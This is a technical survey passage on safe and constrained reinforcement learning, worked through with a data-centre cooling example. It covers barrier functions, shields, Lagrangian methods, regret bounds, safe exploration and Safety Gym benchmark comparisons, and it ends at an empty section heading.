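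$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. For the plant, let $h$ be 27 degrees minus the hall's temperature and let $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$ per minute.

| Temperature | Margin $h$ | What the inequality requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | a rise of at most 0.2 degrees a minute |
| 26.5 | 0.5 | a rise of at most 0.05 degrees a minute |
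| 27 | 0 | no rise |
| 28 | −1 | a fall of at least 0.1 degrees a minute |

The margin can shrink by at most a tenth of its current size per minute, so it never falls below zero. Ames and colleagues prove more generally that, under some smoothness conditions, a system that starts in the safe set and obeys the inequality stays in the set. Engineers call this forward invariance. Some earlier conditions required $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout the safe set, which would stop the hall from warming up at all.

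To filter a policy, the controller again picks the action nearest to the policy's choice that satisfies the inequality. With one barrier and no limits on the action, a formula much like the safety layer's gives this action. But the safety layer lets the hall use up its whole margin in a single step, while the barrier slows the hall as it approaches the limit.

The last row of the table covers the case where noise or a modelling error has already pushed the hall over its limit. The inequality then allows only actions that should bring it back. But $\dot h$ is calculated from $f$ and $g$, and if these are badly wrong, an action that satisfies the inequality in the calculation may still let the hall heat up.

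When equipment is limited, the simple margin $h$ may not be a valid barrier, because in some states no available action satisfies the inequality. Ames and colleagues describe a way to find a smaller safe set from a known emergency manoeuvre. For the plant, this manoeuvre could be full cooling, with $h$ redefined as the smallest margin the hall would ever have if full cooling began now. If the hall warms by another degree before the chillers respond, a hall at 25.5 degrees has a margin of 0.5, and one at 26.2 is already outside the set. Within the set, full cooling always satisfies the inequality, so the filter always has a safe action. Computing this $h$ and its slope becomes hard when the state has many variables.

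Delay can also mean that the action doesn't appear in $\dot h$. A valve may change the temperature of the cooling water first and the air later, so the valve setting doesn't affect how fast the air is warming now. Exponential barrier functions therefore constrain a higher derivative of $h$, such as how quickly the warming speeds up or slows down. They also require that the hall isn't already warming too fast for its margin when the filter starts.

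### Learning a barrier from logs

Designing a valid barrier by hand takes a good deal of knowledge about the system. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn one from recorded data. If $\ell(x)$ is the present safety margin, their barrier $B$ should satisfy

$$B(x_t) = \min\bigl\{\ell(x_t),\; \max_{u} B(x_{t+1})\bigr\}$$

So $B$ is the smallest margin the system will have, now or later, if it acts as safely as it can. The maximum over actions is hard to estimate from logs because they contain results only for the actions that someone took. V-OCBF replaces the maximum with a regression that gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data, which avoids guessing about actions that nobody tried.

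The filter also needs equations of motion at run time to calculate how an action would change $B$. A second neural network learns these from the same logs. Tayal and colleagues do not use this network to train the barrier. In their test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and 98.28% of episodes were safe, compared with 94.64% when the barrier's training also relied on the learned equations.

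The rate was 99.52% with the true equations at run time, so errors in the learned equations don't explain all the failures. It was 97.03% for models with half the usual training and 96.32% for those with a quarter. This gradual decline is encouraging, but even the best of these rates would be poor for a per-step constraint on a live system. Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

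If no action satisfies the inequality, V-OCBF relaxes the inequality but heavily penalises the amount of relaxation. The filter therefore always returns an action, but the action is not always safe. In the experiments, the relaxation stayed close to zero.

The training data also contained more dangerous situations than a plant's logs would. The data came from 1,500 simulated drives with random steering, and a policy that copied them was safe in under half of its episodes.

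### What the policy learns behind a filter

A filter changes the action but not the proposal, and this affects what the policy learns. In the safety-layer example, the layer changed the policy's proposed cuts of 20% and 10% to 10.4% and 2.8%. It would have produced the same action if the policy had proposed the more dangerous cuts of 24% and 13%. Both proposals lead to the same temperature and electricity bill, so the reward does not favour the safer one. If someone then removes the layer, the hall could overheat within a minute.

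When a shield replaces a learner's action, Alshiekh and colleagues assign the reward that follows to the action the system carried out. The blocked action can either earn the same reward or receive a penalty. If it earns the same reward, the best policy may well include unsafe proposals, which do no harm while the shield is on. A penalty teaches the policy to avoid unsafe proposals without any real violation, but it does not guarantee that the final policy makes none. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

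The penalty can also lead the policy to earn less reward. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. Only a version without penalties found the shortest route. In that version, the policy ranked three actions at each step, and the shield carried out the first safe one.

Alternatively, the shield can first give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, much like the action search used in commercial cooling. The policy then never proposes an unsafe action, but it also learns nothing about the actions left off the list. Without the shield, it would rank those actions arbitrarily.

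A shield does not stop ordinary learning algorithms from converging, because it acts as part of the learner's environment. Alshiekh and colleagues show that existing convergence proofs still apply if the learner can observe the shield's internal state and the rule for replacing actions stays fixed. Improving the shield's model halfway through training changes the problem that the policy is learning to solve.

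Policies can still learn to act safely while a filter is in place. Dalal and colleagues' videos of the spaceship in the corridor show the safety layer intervening less often as training goes on, because the policy gradually learns to steer away from the walls itself. The researchers do not report testing the trained policy with the layer switched off.

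## What can be proved about safety during learning?

When engineers know exactly how a system responds to every action, there is nothing to learn. If the system also has finitely many states and actions, standard software can compute the best feasible policy. The calculation works with frequencies. Write $\rho(s,a)$ for the share of time that the system spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted as in the return. Let $p_0(s)$ be the probability that a run starts in $s$, and $P(s'|s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The best frequencies solve

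$$\max_{\rho \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

$$\sum_a \rho(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,\rho(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'$$

The last equation requires the time spent in each state to match how often runs start there or arrive from elsewhere. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its total over all actions in state $s$ gives the probability with which the policy should pick $a$ there.

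The objective and constraints are linear in $\rho$, so the problem is a linear program. In the cooling plant, the setting is chosen once a day and one day does not affect the next, so the only variables are $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$, the shares of days on settings A and B. The problem is then to maximise $8\rho_A + 14\rho_B$ subject to $\rho_A + \rho_B = 1$ and $10\rho_B \le 4$. The solution is the same mixture as before, with B on 40% of days.

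The same problem is awkward when written in terms of action probabilities, because averaging two policies' probabilities need not average their results. Suppose a plant saves one unit of electricity if it keeps the chillers off for two hours in a row, and it turns them off independently with probability $p$ in each hour. The expected saving is $p^2$, so a policy halfway between "never" and "always" saves a quarter of a unit. Averaging the two policies' frequencies instead gives a saving of half a unit, which the plant can achieve by tossing a coin in the first hour and repeating the result in the second.

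The linear program has one unknown for each state-action pair. Twenty sensors with ten possible readings each give $10^{20}$ states, and on most live systems nobody knows $P$.

### Zero duality gap

The multiplier loop needs neither a list of states nor a model. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that using a multiplier can, in principle, achieve the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. The duality gap is the difference between the best value when $\lambda$ is fixed first and the best value when the policy is fixed first. For the plant, the gap is 2.4 if the plant has to commit to A or B, and zero if it can mix them.

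The theorem holds for continuous states and actions as well as finite ones. It assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The second assumption, called Slater's condition, holds for the plant because A has no hot minutes and the limit is 4.

The proof uses the curve of the best return against the limit. For the plant, the best saving rises in a straight line from 8% at a limit of 0 to 14% at a limit of 10, then stays flat. Mixing the frequencies of two policies always gives the frequencies of some policy, so the curve never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. It therefore has a tangent at the chosen limit, and the tangent's slope, 0.6 here, is the multiplier that closes the gap.

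*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper that builds on the theorem, concludes that lack of convexity can't be what limits learning with weighted rewards. In the plant example, the limit appears to come from the tie between A, B and their mixtures at $\lambda = 0.6$. Because of this tie, the right multiplier determines the right value but not a policy that achieves it.

Paternain and colleagues also analyse the multiplier loop. Their theorem bounds the dual value, which is the best score any policy can get at the current $\lambda$, although their abstract describes the result as convergence to the optimal solution. For the plant, the dual value is exactly 10.4 at $\lambda = 0.6$, even if the loop has just picked B and the hall is about to overheat for 10 minutes.

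Neural networks also add a small gap. Suppose that reward and cost are at most 1 per step, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the relevant multiplier is 1. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within 0.001 in every state, Paternain and colleagues' bound on the gap is 0.2, compared with a maximum possible return of 100. However, they point out that most networks in use can't represent arbitrary distributions, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread. A network that can output only one setting for the plant would bring back the full gap of 2.4.

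The gap can also return when the model is not known exactly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability lies in a known interval and the policy must satisfy its limit for the worst value in that interval. The gap is zero if the interval is a single point, but it can be positive otherwise. Reward and cost may have different worst cases, so a single set of frequencies no longer describes both.

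### Two ways to add up violations

A learner that starts without a model is bound to make mistakes, and theorists measure them by regret. This is the total return lost over $K$ episodes compared with running the best feasible policy from the start. They add up the excess cost in the same way, and there are two versions of the sum:

$$\text{with cancellation: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr) \qquad \text{without: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr)$$

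Researchers call the first version weak and the second strong. The multiplier loop for the plant ended in the cycle A, A, B, A, B. If each policy runs for one day, the sums are as follows.

| Day | Setting | Hot minutes | Excess, with cancellation | Excess, without | Savings lost against 10.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | −4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | A | 0 | −4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | B | 10 | +6 | 6 | −3.6 |
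| 4 | A | 0 | −4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | B | 10 | +6 | 6 | −3.6 |
| Total | | 20 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

With cancellation, the plant has no regret and no violation, however long the cycle continues, but without it the plant accumulates 12 minutes of violation every five days, or 876 minutes a year.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, argue for the stricter count with the example of a vehicle: driving very carefully in one episode doesn't make up for hitting a wall in the previous one. That is true, but the stricter count doesn't fully provide the protection this example calls for. Both sums use each policy's *expected* cost, so choosing between A and B with a weighted coin toss every morning never counts as a violation if B has a 40% chance, yet it exposes the servers to 10 hot minutes just as often as the cycle does. The stricter count does add assurance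 about the policies themselves. An operator who stops the coin-tossing plant on any day is left with a feasible policy, whereas the cycle may leave the operator with B.

### Learning without cancellation

In 2020, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta analysed several ways to learn an unknown finite CMDP, all of which rely on optimism. The learner estimates the reward, cost and transitions of each action from the data so far, then adjusts the estimates in the action's favour by an amount that shrinks as it gathers data. An action it has rarely tried therefore gets a higher estimated reward and a lower estimated cost than the data alone would give, which leads the learner to try it. This is an efficient way to learn, but the learner finds out that some actions are unsafe by taking them.

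Their results differ by method. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) recounts that, for learners that solve a linear program before each episode, regret and violations grow more slowly than the number of episodes, even without cancellation. The proofs for learners with a multiplier worked only with cancellation, because these methods oscillate. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a multiplier method could do better.

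Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient method that updates policy and multiplier together. They add two terms to the Lagrangian, a bonus for policies that choose more randomly and a quadratic term in $\lambda$, both weighted by a small number $\tau$. The multiplier update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\tau)\,\lambda_k + \eta\,\bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr)$$

and the program keeps the result between zero and a fixed maximum. Each update now leaks away a little of the old multiplier. In the plant's equations of motion, where the share of days with B swung around 0.4 like a mass on a spring, both terms act as friction.

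With $\tau = 0.1$, the friction makes the plant settle slightly over the limit, at 4.06 hot minutes a day. The multiplier holds steady only when a lasting excess of $\tau\lambda$, about 0.06, offsets its decay. The method therefore uses a smaller $\tau$ when more episodes are planned. An operator who wants the policies strictly within the limit can also train against a slightly lower limit.

Müller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the regret and the violations without cancellation are at most a constant times $K^{0.93}$. They assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and Slater's condition. The algorithm doesn't need to be given a strictly safe policy, but the parameter settings in the theorem depend on the size of such a policy's safety margin.

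Sublinear growth means that the average violation per episode tends to zero, as does the share of episodes with a violation above any given size. But $K^{0.93}$ grows only slightly more slowly than $K$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the average violation takes about 16,000 times as many episodes at this rate, compared with four times as many at the $\sqrt{K}$ rate that linear-programming methods achieve.

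In simulations of a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the plain multiplier method kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran, while the damped version converged. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the plain method's oscillations but not their size. The damped version ran with hand-tuned settings because the theorem's settings would have needed many episodes to show any benefit.

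In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (ICLR 2025), Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues claim the best possible growth rate for regret and violation without cancellation, using a method that improves its policy step by step without solving a linear program. Known lower bounds rule out a general rate better than $\sqrt{K}$.

### Guarantees for the final policy

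A small total violation doesn't guarantee that the last policy is safe, even if the total doesn't let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. If a learner violates its limit only in episodes 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, violations become increasingly rare, but training may still stop on one of them.

One remedy is to store all the policies and pick one at random for each episode. This turns a guarantee on the average into a guarantee for the mixture, but requires keeping thousands of networks. Averaging the networks' parameters gives a single policy, but Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

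A method published in September 2026 has a proven bound for the last policy itself. It uses the same two damping terms as Müller and colleagues' method, whose proof requires shrinking $\tau$ in proportion to $\epsilon^2$ and raising the cap on the multiplier to reach an error of $\epsilon$. In the new proof, the cap stays fixed and $\tau$ shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$.

The table compares bounds on the number of episodes until the last policy is within about $\epsilon$ of both the best return and the cost limit. The bounds from Kitamura and colleagues (2024) and Zuo, Wang and He (2026) are given as Tran and colleagues report them. All the bounds are for finite problems and omit constants and logarithms.

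| Method | Episodes needed | Increase when $\epsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-14}$ | 16,384 times |
| Kitamura and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-7}$ | 128 times |
| Zuo, Wang and He | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times |
| Tran and colleagues, fresh data for each policy | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Tran and colleagues, reusing all past data | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times |
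| Lower bound for any method | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

Tran and colleagues' main advance is that their bounds also cover systems too large to list state by state, provided that the rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a known set of features, or that the learner's function class meets a similar condition. The number of features then replaces the number of states in the bounds.

The figures are still far from practical. Suppose the plant makes 24 hourly decisions a day and has one limit, counted in hot hours. With ten features for each of the two networks, a safety margin of one hour and a target error of one hour, the formula for reused data gives about $10^{25}$ days. This is an upper bound with its constant omitted, and learning may be much faster in practice. In the paper's small synthetic problem, the damped method was far steadier than the undamped one over 15,000 updates.

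If the policy network can't represent the ideal update exactly, the bound also includes an error term that grows with the cube root of the misfit and that more data can't remove. The theorem covers only the final policy, so its guarantee could hold even if a plant overheated on every day of training.

### Why zero violations need prior knowledge

None of these learners is safe from its first episode, and better mathematics can't change that. Suppose the plant has a new cooling valve, and the installers may have wired it either way round. With one wiring, the command "open" cools the hall and "close" overheats it for 10 minutes, and with the other the effects are reversed. The learner must send one of the two commands each day, and has no data yet.

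The two worlds look identical on the first morning, so the learner must behave the same way in both. If it chooses "open" with probability $q$, its expected number of hot minutes is $10(1-q)$ in the first world and $10q$ in the second. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, above the limit of 4. A coin toss gives 5 in both worlds, and any other value of $q$ gives more than 5 in one of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner has no information about which world it is in.

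For the same reason, Müller and colleagues claim safety only in most episodes, never in all of them.

The argument fails if the learner has a third command that the operators know to be safe, such as leaving the valve alone. The learner can then stay within its limit forever by never touching the valve, but it never learns which way the valve is wired. To improve on the old controller, it also needs a way to try new actions at a bounded risk.

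### What a known safe policy buys

An average limit lets a plant try an unknown setting without breaking the limit. Suppose operators know that setting A produces no hot minutes but know nothing about B, which might overheat the hall for all 1,440 minutes of a day. If the plant chooses B at random on one day in 360, its expected cost is at most 4 hot minutes a day, even in the worst case. However, it waits about a year, on average, for the first trial of B. If engineers can rule out more than 40 hot minutes a day under B, the plant can try it on one day in ten. Each trial adds data that can rule out more of the bad cases, so the share of days with B can rise over time.

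The wait depends on how much of the limit the safe policy leaves unused. If A averages 3 hot minutes a day, the margin falls from 4 minutes to 1. Without other knowledge of B, the plant may then use B on only about one day in 1,440, which makes the wait four times as long.

Confirming that a setting is safe also takes time, and it takes longer the closer the setting is to the limit. Suppose a new setting's hot minutes vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 5, and operators accept it once its measured average is two standard errors below the limit. A setting that is truly 1 minute under the limit needs about 100 days of data. One that is half a minute under needs about 400 days, and one that is a tenth of a minute under needs about 10,000.

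The same tendency is stronger in general bounds. In 2022, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári published near-optimal bounds on the number of samples that constrained problems need. In the bounds by Tran and colleagues for finite problems, the margin of the safest policy has the same exponent as the target error, so halving the margin multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by 64 if the learner reuses its data and by 1,024 if it doesn't. These are upper bounds, so learning with a small margin may take fewer episodes.

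Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, use a known policy to give a stricter guarantee. In data-centre cooling, one of their examples, the known policy is a rule-based controller. Such controllers have a long record of keeping temperatures in range but may waste energy. At every step of every episode, including the first, the new policy's running total of cost must not exceed the old controller's total by more than a fixed percentage plus a small allowance per step. Suppose the percentage is 50% and the allowance is 0.001 per minute. If the old controller would have accumulated a cost of 2 between midnight and noon, the new policy can have accumulated at most 3.72.

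Nobody can observe what the old controller would have done on the same day, so the method uses known bounds on how sharply costs and future states respond to a change of action. It also assumes that small disturbances stay bounded while the old controller is running. It uses the bounds and this assumption to calculate how much each departure from the old controller's action could add to costs, now or later, and limits the new policy to departures that fit within the remaining allowance.

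A count of hot minutes can't be used as a cost here, because the method requires costs that change gradually and the count jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. The number of degrees above the limit would work. The guarantee also depends on the old controller, because the new policy may overheat the hall on any day when the old controller would have done so.

### Beyond small finite problems

Two recent methods extend safety during learning to continuous systems. Both use Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction with a range of uncertainty.

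Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit what the learner can change on the live system. They first use logs to train a policy that takes two targets as inputs, one for return and one for cost. The real cost often misses its target. For example, a plant with a target of 4 hot minutes might produce 7, or only 1. Once the policy is in service, the method tunes only the two targets and doesn't change the network.

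The method starts from a pair of targets that engineers already know to be safe, and models how actual cost depends on the targets. It then tries only pairs for which the upper end of the predicted cost range is within the limit. A known bound on how quickly cost can change with the targets determines how far it can move from the safe pair. Suppose the limit is 4 hot minutes, a cost target of 1 minute yields at most 2 hot minutes, and each extra minute on the target adds at most one more. The plant can then try any cost target up to 3 minutes.

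The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the method deploys has an expected cost within the limit. Adjusting two numbers takes far fewer trials than adjusting a network, which helps when each trial takes a day on a working plant. However, the method finds nearly the best targets, and the corresponding policy may still be far from the best available. The paper acknowledges this and warns that a few unsafe deployments may occur in practice, because the statistical model isn't always accurate.

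In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) let the whole policy change. Engineers supply a rough model of the system, a bound on how wrong it can be, and at least one policy that would be safe by some margin under every system consistent with that bound. The algorithm draws many possible versions of the system from a Gaussian process. Before each episode, it picks the policy with the best predicted return among those that meet a slightly tightened cost limit in *every* version. After each episode, it uses the new data to correct the versions that have become implausible.

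To make sure it learns enough, the algorithm also requires each new policy to visit situations where the model is still uncertain by at least a set amount. It stops exploring when no safe policy can meet this requirement. The requirement has no effect when the highest-reward policy already meets it.

With high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. The proof requires at least one of the sampled versions to be very close to the real system, and the margin of the initial safe policy determines how close. Suppose the plant's state consists of four temperatures, each with random noise of 0.1 degrees a minute. An episode is a day of 1,440 minutes, and the initial policy has a margin of one hot minute. The formula then requires a version that predicts every next temperature to within about a forty-millionth of a degree, and halving the margin would halve the allowed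 error.

The required number of versions also grows very quickly with the number of state variables. If the bound on the model's error is 2 in the paper's units, a system with four state variables needs at least 9,000 versions for 95% confidence, and one with ten needs at least 1.5 billion. Accounting for precision raises these figures further. Vignola and colleagues call the number a conservative worst case and report that far fewer versions were enough in their experiments.

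The final policy is nearly the best that the algorithm can reach by gradual changes without leaving the safe set. The algorithm won't find a much more economical way to run the plant if every route to it passes through settings that overheat the hall.

For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, making 60 control decisions a second with 45 numbers as input. After training on recorded drives, the car kept improving on the track and stayed within its cost limit in all three repetitions. The theorem doesn't apply to the ensemble, so the experiment is the only evidence of safety on the real car.

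## Do the algorithms keep to their limits in simulation?

Researchers can predict little from the proofs about how a large neural network will behave in practice, so they mostly judge these algorithms by running them on simulated robots. Many still use tasks that originated in Safety Gym, a benchmark by Ray and colleagues. OpenAI's release note, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the benchmark as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train, such as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

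### The tasks and the limit

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, Car steers with two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and must first learn to walk. Each robot can be given one of three tasks: reach a series of goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. The surroundings contain danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and wrong buttons. The simulator rearranges the layout for every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a route. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of danger, which makes 18 constrained environments.

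Each step counts as either safe or unsafe, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, a number many later papers kept. A robot can therefore spend 2.5% of its time in violation and still pass. For the cooling plant, the same share of a day would be 36 minutes of being too hot. Severity isn't counted either, so 25 steps inside one danger zone count the same as 25 separate collisions.

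### CPO against a plain multiplier

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two plain multiplier methods, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, and with PPO and TRPO, which ignored the costs. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. Excess cost is the amount by which the average episode cost exceeds 25.

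| Method | Return | Excess cost at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess over the limit. The multiplier methods removed nearly all of it, but they also lost at least two thirds of the return. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero, and CPO's excess was slightly larger than PPO's.

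These results contradict CPO's original experiments, and Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors, which seem to stop CPO from meeting the limit in nearly all of these environments. They infer that these environments are harder than those in the earlier tests. They also left out cost shaping, so CPO ran without one of its two safeguards.

The multiplier methods have approximation errors too. One plausible reason they cope better is that the multiplier accumulates the *measured* excess. If a biased estimate holds the cost at 40, the multiplier keeps rising until the cost comes down. CPO recalculates its correction at each update, so the same bias can return every time. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results don't show the best each class can do.

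### Newer versions of the benchmark

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the Safety Gym benchmark because it depended on a software package that lost support after 2021. They added two robots, tasks such as circling and running under a speed limit, scenarios with several agents, and tasks where the policy receives only camera images. They also adjusted the Point and Car models to reduce oscillation, so scores from the two benchmarks are not strictly comparable even when the tasks have the same name. Their library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms, which they ran in 54 environments.

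*OmniSafe* (2023) is a modular software framework for the same kind of research. Shared code removes some accidental differences between papers, but it also encourages researchers to run rival methods with default settings, which may not suit a new test.

### When the limit is zero

Kanwar and colleagues argue that robots near people can't be allowed any collisions, so they set the limit to zero. A zero limit causes problems for older methods. Costs are never negative, so a multiplier can rise but never fall. CPO is almost always over the limit, so it keeps taking recovery steps, which don't take the reward into account.

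Recovery steps can also steer the policy away from good behaviour. Suppose the plant has a thrifty mode that is safe as long as the fans stay on, but the untrained policy sometimes turns them off. A recovery step makes the policy leave the fans on more often but also use the thrifty mode less. By the time the policy has learned to use the mode safely, it may hardly use it at all. Kanwar and colleagues prove, for a small example of this kind, that under CPO's exact update, the policy never enters the useful state more often than it did at the start.

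Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the best available cost reduction, 75% in the main tests. Suppose a step aimed only at safety would remove 10 hot minutes and a step aimed only at reward would add 2. The update must then remove at least 7.5 hot minutes, which takes a mixture of about 79% safety step and 21% reward step. For finite problems, they prove that the exact version converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. The practical version has a weaker guarantee, which assumes exact slopes and sufficiently small steps.

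The comparison covered eleven methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million training steps and five runs each. All ten older methods had a cost limit of zero. The table shows results for seven of the methods on the harder version of Point Goal. A clean episode is one without violations.

| Method | Return | Average cost | Clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
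| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

No method came close to zero violations on this task. The two safest methods had negative returns, which a robot gets for moving away from its goal. SB-TRPO was the only method in the table that completed more than half its episodes without violations and had a return well above zero. At least 98% of its episodes were free of violations on the three easier tasks, compared with between 66% and 79% on the four harder ones.

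SB-TRPO's Point Goal policy had an average cost of 18, which would meet the usual limit of 25. Yet about a third of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56.

SB-TRPO did not do best on every task. On Hopper, CPO got slightly more reward (880 against 860) and had no violations. On Swimmer, P3O got a reward of 110 against SB-TRPO's 49, but only 88% of its episodes had no violations, compared with 98% of SB-TRPO's.

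Part of SB-TRPO's lead also seems to come from the zero limit. Kanwar and colleagues reran four older methods with a limit of 15 and measured their safe reward, which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. On Point Goal, the multiplier method RCPO then had a safe reward of 1.0 with 71% clean episodes, not far from SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%. On Car Circle, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11, above SB-TRPO's 7.5, but its share of clean episodes fell from 97% to 69%. Kanwar and colleagues say that the looser limit brought no substantial gain in reward on the easier tasks. That fits Swimmer, where CPO went from 99% clean episodes to almost none and still had almost no safe reward, but it doesn't fit C-TRPO's result on Car Circle.

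The settings also favoured the new method somewhat. Kanwar and colleagues chose the 75% after trying values between 60% and 90%, while the older methods ran with SafePO's defaults. Nearby values gave a gradual trade-off between reward and safety, so the 75% was not a lucky choice. How they estimated advantages mattered more. When they used a learned model and kept the 75%, the safe reward on Car Goal rose from 1.4 to 5.9 and the share of clean episodes fell from 66% to 40%.

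They assume that training takes place in simulation, leave safety during training outside their scope, and recommend adding run-time safeguards in service.

### Do the rankings hold up?

New methods usually do best in their own authors' tests. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their method achieves better returns and better constraint satisfaction than its competitors on most tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report beating every baseline by a large margin on all sixteen navigation tasks they tried. Each paper picks its own competitors and settings, so these claims may all be correct, but together they don't establish a ranking.

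Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent comparison in *CRAX*, although one of the seven safe methods they tested came from earlier work by Tomilin. They rewrote the methods to run on graphics processors and tested them on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with the usual limit of 25. Each method had ten runs of 500 million steps, fifty times as long as the Point and Car runs in 2019. No method was best across the tasks, and learning safe policies from camera images remained largely unsolved. The comparison doesn't include CPO or SB-TRPO, so it can't confirm the results of Kanwar and colleagues.

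Neither CPO nor the multiplier method is consistently better at keeping to its limit. CPO broke its limit almost everywhere in Safety Gym, but it was the only algorithm whose average stayed within the limit in Tetteh and Fleming's tests. PPO-Lagrangian came close to its limit in 2019 but exceeded it on four of the nine tasks in the CSPO paper.

Chance accounts for some of these differences. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the initial network and the random choices during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two earlier studies of ordinary reinforcement learning. In one, Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that didn't overlap. In the other, Agarwal and colleagues found that comparisons based on five runs per Atari game would show an improvement from noise alone about half the time. When they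 accounted for the uncertainty, several published improvements disappeared or reversed.

Ray and colleagues used three runs, which give a very rough average. With three runs, a standard 95% confidence interval extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. With five runs it extends 1.2, and with ten 0.7. Tomilin and colleagues found that their own intervals narrowed a lot up to five runs and only a little after that.

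Even an exact repeat of an experiment may give different results. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) warns that results on its FormulaOne task can differ substantially between runs with the same configuration. Two independent sets of runs on one version of that task also had different outcomes.

### What the reported numbers can hide

An average over several training runs may not match the behaviour of any single trained policy. In tests by Kanwar and colleagues on Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian's average share of clean episodes was 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Five runs would give about those figures if three were always clean and two never were. An engineer who trains one policy gets the result of a single run, and so needs to know how often training fails.

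Final results also leave out violations during training. Kanwar and colleagues base their main table on the last 50 episodes. Ray and colleagues counted unsafe steps over the whole run, and by that measure the multiplier methods still had about a quarter as many as unconstrained PPO. Even a run that averages exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode throughout has 250,000 of them after 10 million steps. Ray and colleagues note that algorithms that don't store past data must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Their measure also misses variation between episodes, since a policy that alternates between 0 and 50 unsafe steps per episode has the same average as one with a steady 25.

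Tuning adds violations that aren't counted in the results. Each setting a researcher tries and rejects needs its own training runs. If someone tries four values with five runs each, at 20 million steps a run, the search takes 400 million steps before the final experiment starts. This is practical in a simulator, but at one step a minute the cooling plant would need about 760 years.

### What carries over to a live system

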